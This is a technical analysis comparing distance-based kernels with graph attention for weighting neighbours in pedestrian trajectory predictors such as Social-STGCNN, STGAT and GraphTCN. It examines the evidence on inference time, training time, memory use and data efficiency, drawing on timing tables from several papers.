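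*Stochastic Sampling Simulation for Pedestrian Trajectory Prediction* (2019) gives realistic values of $N$, with averages of about 6 to 7 people per time step in most ETH and UCY scenes and 27 in the busiest. The table also includes a crowd of 500 and uses 64 inputs and outputs.

| People | Kernel | Original attention | GATv2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 31,808 | 32,704 (+2.8%) | 63,616 |
| 27 | 157,248 | 160,704 (+2.2%) | 314,496 |
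| 500 | 18,048,000 | 18,112,000 (+0.4%) | 36,096,000 |

For original attention, this agrees with Veličković and colleagues, who describe its computation as "on par" with that of graph convolution. The extra computation is more noticeable for GATv2, which, unlike original attention, can rank neighbours differently for different people. In a layer with 2 inputs and 5 outputs, original attention adds 22% more multiplications for seven people, but that is only 70.

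### What made Social-STGCNN small and fast

Social-STGCNN's reported reductions are far larger than these counts could explain. Mohamed and colleagues compared it with four earlier predictors on an Nvidia GTX 1080Ti graphics card, averaging inference time over several single steps.

| Model | Parameters | Time per step (s) |
|---|---|---|
| Social-LSTM | 264,000 | 1.1789 |
| SR-LSTM | 64,900 | 0.1578 |
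| PIF | 360,300 | 0.1145 |
| Social-GAN | 46,300 | 0.0968 |
| Social-STGCNN | 7,600 | 0.0020 |

None of the four earlier models is a graph attention network, although SR-LSTM does learn how to weight neighbours. The comparison does not include STGAT and Social-BiGAT, the models that Honarvar and Diaz-Mercado criticise. All four earlier models use recurrent networks, which must process time steps one after another. Social-STGCNN uses convolutions and predicts all 12 future positions at once. Mohamed and colleagues credit the savings to replacing the recurrent networks in this way and to dropping the separate layers that pooled their outputs, not to the kernel.

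The paper links the short inference time to the small number of parameters, but its own figures don't fit this explanation well. PIF has the most parameters and is still ten times as fast as Social-LSTM.

Using an attention head in a layer with 2 inputs and 5 outputs would add 10 parameters to Social-STGCNN, which has about 38,700 fewer parameters than Social-GAN. Almost all of the reported reduction therefore comes from the backbone.

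### The time it takes to build the graph

Li, Eiffert and colleagues (2020), in *Attentional-GCNN*, timed Social-STGCNN again on a GTX 1080Ti with an Intel Xeon E5v4 processor. The model took 4.2 milliseconds to produce 20 sample paths once the graph was built. Building the graph, which includes computing the kernel, took another 18.96 milliseconds. Li and colleagues left graph-building time out of their main comparison and say that Mohamed and colleagues did the same.

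The kernel model takes about 23 milliseconds in total when the time to compute the graph is included. On the same machine, PCGAN, a recurrent model with attention, took 18.63 milliseconds, apparently for a single sample. The kernel model is therefore faster than PCGAN only when the graph computation is left out. Li and colleagues attribute the slowdown to unoptimised code that runs on the CPU, so a better implementation could probably restore much of the speed advantage.

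Li and colleagues' own model computes its "attention" as a softmax over distances with no trained parameters, which makes it another kernel rather than attention in the usual sense. The model also has 7,600 parameters. As printed, the formula raises $e$ to the distance instead of minus the distance, so it would give A, B and C weights of 0.04, 0.11 and 0.84, although the text says that closer neighbours get more weight. Li and colleagues also report that the public code for Social-STGCNN builds its graph from relative velocities, which supports the two later papers that describe the kernel this way.

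A version of the model that makes one forecast instead of 20 took 1.0 millisecond. The number of forecasts can therefore affect speed more than the choice of neighbour weights does.

### Attention without recurrence

A fairer comparison needs an attention model that also avoids recurrence, such as *GraphTCN* by Wang, Cai and Tan. It uses two graph attention layers at each observed time step and convolutions over time. Its attention scores include the relative position of the two people, so the static ranking of the original layer doesn't apply to it.

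Wang and colleagues timed the models on an Intel Core i9-9880H processor with a batch size of one. Their times are per pedestrian and include data preparation, because some models need extra time to construct the graph.

| Model | Neighbour weights | How it handles time | Time per pedestrian (ms) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Social-STGCNN | kernel | convolution | 8.61 |
| STGAT | attention | recurrence | 3.50 |
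| GraphTCN-G, 20 samples | attention | convolution | 0.75 |

The kernel model, Social-STGCNN, is the slowest of the three in this comparison. The timings show that a predictor can use attention and still be very fast, but not that attention takes less compute than a kernel, since each model ran in its own official code and Social-STGCNN's time includes slow graph construction.

*A Novel Graph based Trajectory Predictor with Pseudo Oracle* (2020) comes closer to isolating the neighbour weights, because it adds a geometric rule to a model that already has attention. The rule uses the true direction to each neighbour to keep those in front of the pedestrian and drop those behind. The times are for one forward pass over 64 scenes on an Intel i7 processor and a GTX 1080.

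| Model | Time (ms) |
|---|---|
| Social-GAN | 20 |
| STGAT | 42 |
| New model, graph attention only | 45 |
| The same with the fixed view rule | 82 |
| The same with a trained function of the viewing angle | 84 |

The fixed rule added 37 milliseconds, and replacing it with a trained function added only 2 more. Even without parameters, a formula can take longer to run than the attention it supplements. Most of the extra time presumably goes into computing an angle for every pair of people, and a faster implementation might reduce it.

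The paper reports that STGAT and its own model are twice as slow as Social-GAN, and attributes this to attention, which both compute at every time step. This is some evidence that attention slows models down, though the models differ in other ways too. However, Wang and colleagues found STGAT eight times as fast as Social-GAN. Since two teams disagree this much about the same two models, small differences in other timing tables mean very little.

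*Semantics-STGCNN* lists 0.302 seconds for Social-STGCNN, about 150 times the original figure.

### Training time

These timings are not a test of the claim about training. Training also involves backpropagation to adjust the network's parameters, and a fixed kernel has none to adjust. The best available comparisons come from other graph tasks.

*Benchmarking Graph Neural Networks* (2020) gave each model roughly the same number of parameters, about 100,000 for most tests and 500,000 for the 16-layer networks below. GCN uses a fixed formula for its neighbour weights and GAT uses attention. The table shows seconds per pass through the training data.

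| Task | GCN | GAT |
|---|---|---|
| Molecules, 4 layers | 2.89 | 2.93 |
| Molecules, 16 layers | 12.78 | 12.98 |
| Artificial graphs (CSL) | 0.40 | 0.61 |
| Artificial graphs (PATTERN) | 118.85 | 20.92 |

On the molecules, attention added less than 2% to the time per pass. The four-layer GAT also needed fewer passes, so it finished training in 0.11 hours, compared with 0.16 for GCN. On PATTERN, GAT was almost six times as fast per pass as GCN. The software probably explains that result, because extra arithmetic can't speed a network up. In another test from the same benchmark, removing attention from GAT raised the time per pass from 68 to 325 seconds.

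In *Fast Graph Representation Learning with PyTorch Geometric* (2019), better softmax code made GAT train up to seven times as fast on a GTX 1080Ti.

Attention takes longer in some comparisons. In *Heterophily-Aware Graph Attention Network* (2023), complete training runs on an RTX 2080Ti took 1.3 to 1.9 times as long for GAT as for GCN on three datasets, but less than half as long on the fourth. In *Long Range Graph Benchmark* (2022), a Transformer took 5% to 127% longer per pass than GCN on five datasets, using an A100, but Transformers differ from GCN in more than how they weight neighbours.

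On small graphs, the extra arithmetic tends to have no noticeable effect on running time. *Architectural Implications of Graph Neural Networks* (2020) measured inference on an RTX 2080Ti and found that CPU work takes most of the time when a graph is small. In *Graph Convolutional Attention* (2026), making an attention model wider added less than 10% to its training time on an RTX A5000, because the size of the graph determined the time per step. A scene with seven pedestrians is a very small graph, although a batch can combine many scenes.

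These results make "greatly" hard to defend as a general claim about attention. They are compatible with anything from no difference to slightly more than a doubling, and code quality can have a larger effect than attention does. Training time also depends on the number of passes through the data. Mohamed and colleagues trained Social-STGCNN for 250 passes with a batch size of 128, while Wang and colleagues trained GraphTCN for 50. Attention may require more computation if the designer also wants presentable attention maps, as the notes to STGAT suggest.

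### Small computers and dense crowds

A delivery robot may have no graphics card, and in the ETH and UCY datasets a new observation arrives every 0.4 seconds. If the times that Wang and colleagues measured scale with the number of people, a scene with 27 pedestrians would take Social-STGCNN about 0.23 seconds and GraphTCN-G about 0.02. On a processor half as fast, Social-STGCNN would not finish before the next observation arrived. A designer with such a computer would do better to work on the code and the backbone first, because replacing attention with a kernel would reduce inference time much less.

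A model that ignores neighbours would need less computation than one that weights them by attention or a geometric kernel. Without its interaction module, GraphTCN's errors rose only from 0.36/0.72 to 0.38/0.78 metres (ADE/FDE, best of four samples). Ignoring neighbours is still risky for a robot that has to avoid collisions, because displacement errors barely reflect collisions.

In dense crowds, memory may be a tighter limit than computation time. According to *Scene Gated Social Graph* (2020), STGAT used 7,503 MB of GPU memory in training, compared with 1,597 MB for a model that links the target to each neighbour but not the neighbours to each other. The paper attributes the difference to STGAT's complete graph. But Social-STGCNN, a kernel model, also uses a complete graph, and limiting links to 5 metres would remove the same ones from an attention model as from a kernel model.

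A kernel would save a lot of memory compared with GATv2 when training on a scene with 500 people, which has 250,000 pairs. A kernel or the original attention layer can store one number per pair, which takes about 1 megabyte at four bytes per number. GATv2 with 64 outputs computes 64 numbers per pair, so software that keeps them all for training needs about 64 megabytes per head at each time step, or 512 megabytes for eight observed steps.

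### Training on a fifth of the data

Mohamed and colleagues also trained Social-STGCNN on random samples of 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of the training data. With 20%, it had a lower ADE than Social-GAN. In the abstract, they claim that it beat the previous best ADE with 20% of the data, but in the main text they claim this about FDE. The claim about FDE is more plausible, because even with all the data, Social-STGCNN beat the best earlier ADE by only 1 centimetre, compared with 19 centimetres for FDE.

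They attribute this data efficiency to the small number of parameters. If they are right, the kernel contributes little to it, because using attention instead would add few parameters. The comparison with Social-GAN also can't isolate the kernel's effect, because Social-GAN is a recurrent model and is trained differently.

A kernel could still help with small datasets because it supplies a rule about which agents matter, which attention would have to learn from few examples. This may be the kernel's best practical advantage if the rule is roughly right. One could test this by training the same backbone on 5% of the basketball recordings three times, with inverse-distance weights, equal weights and attention.
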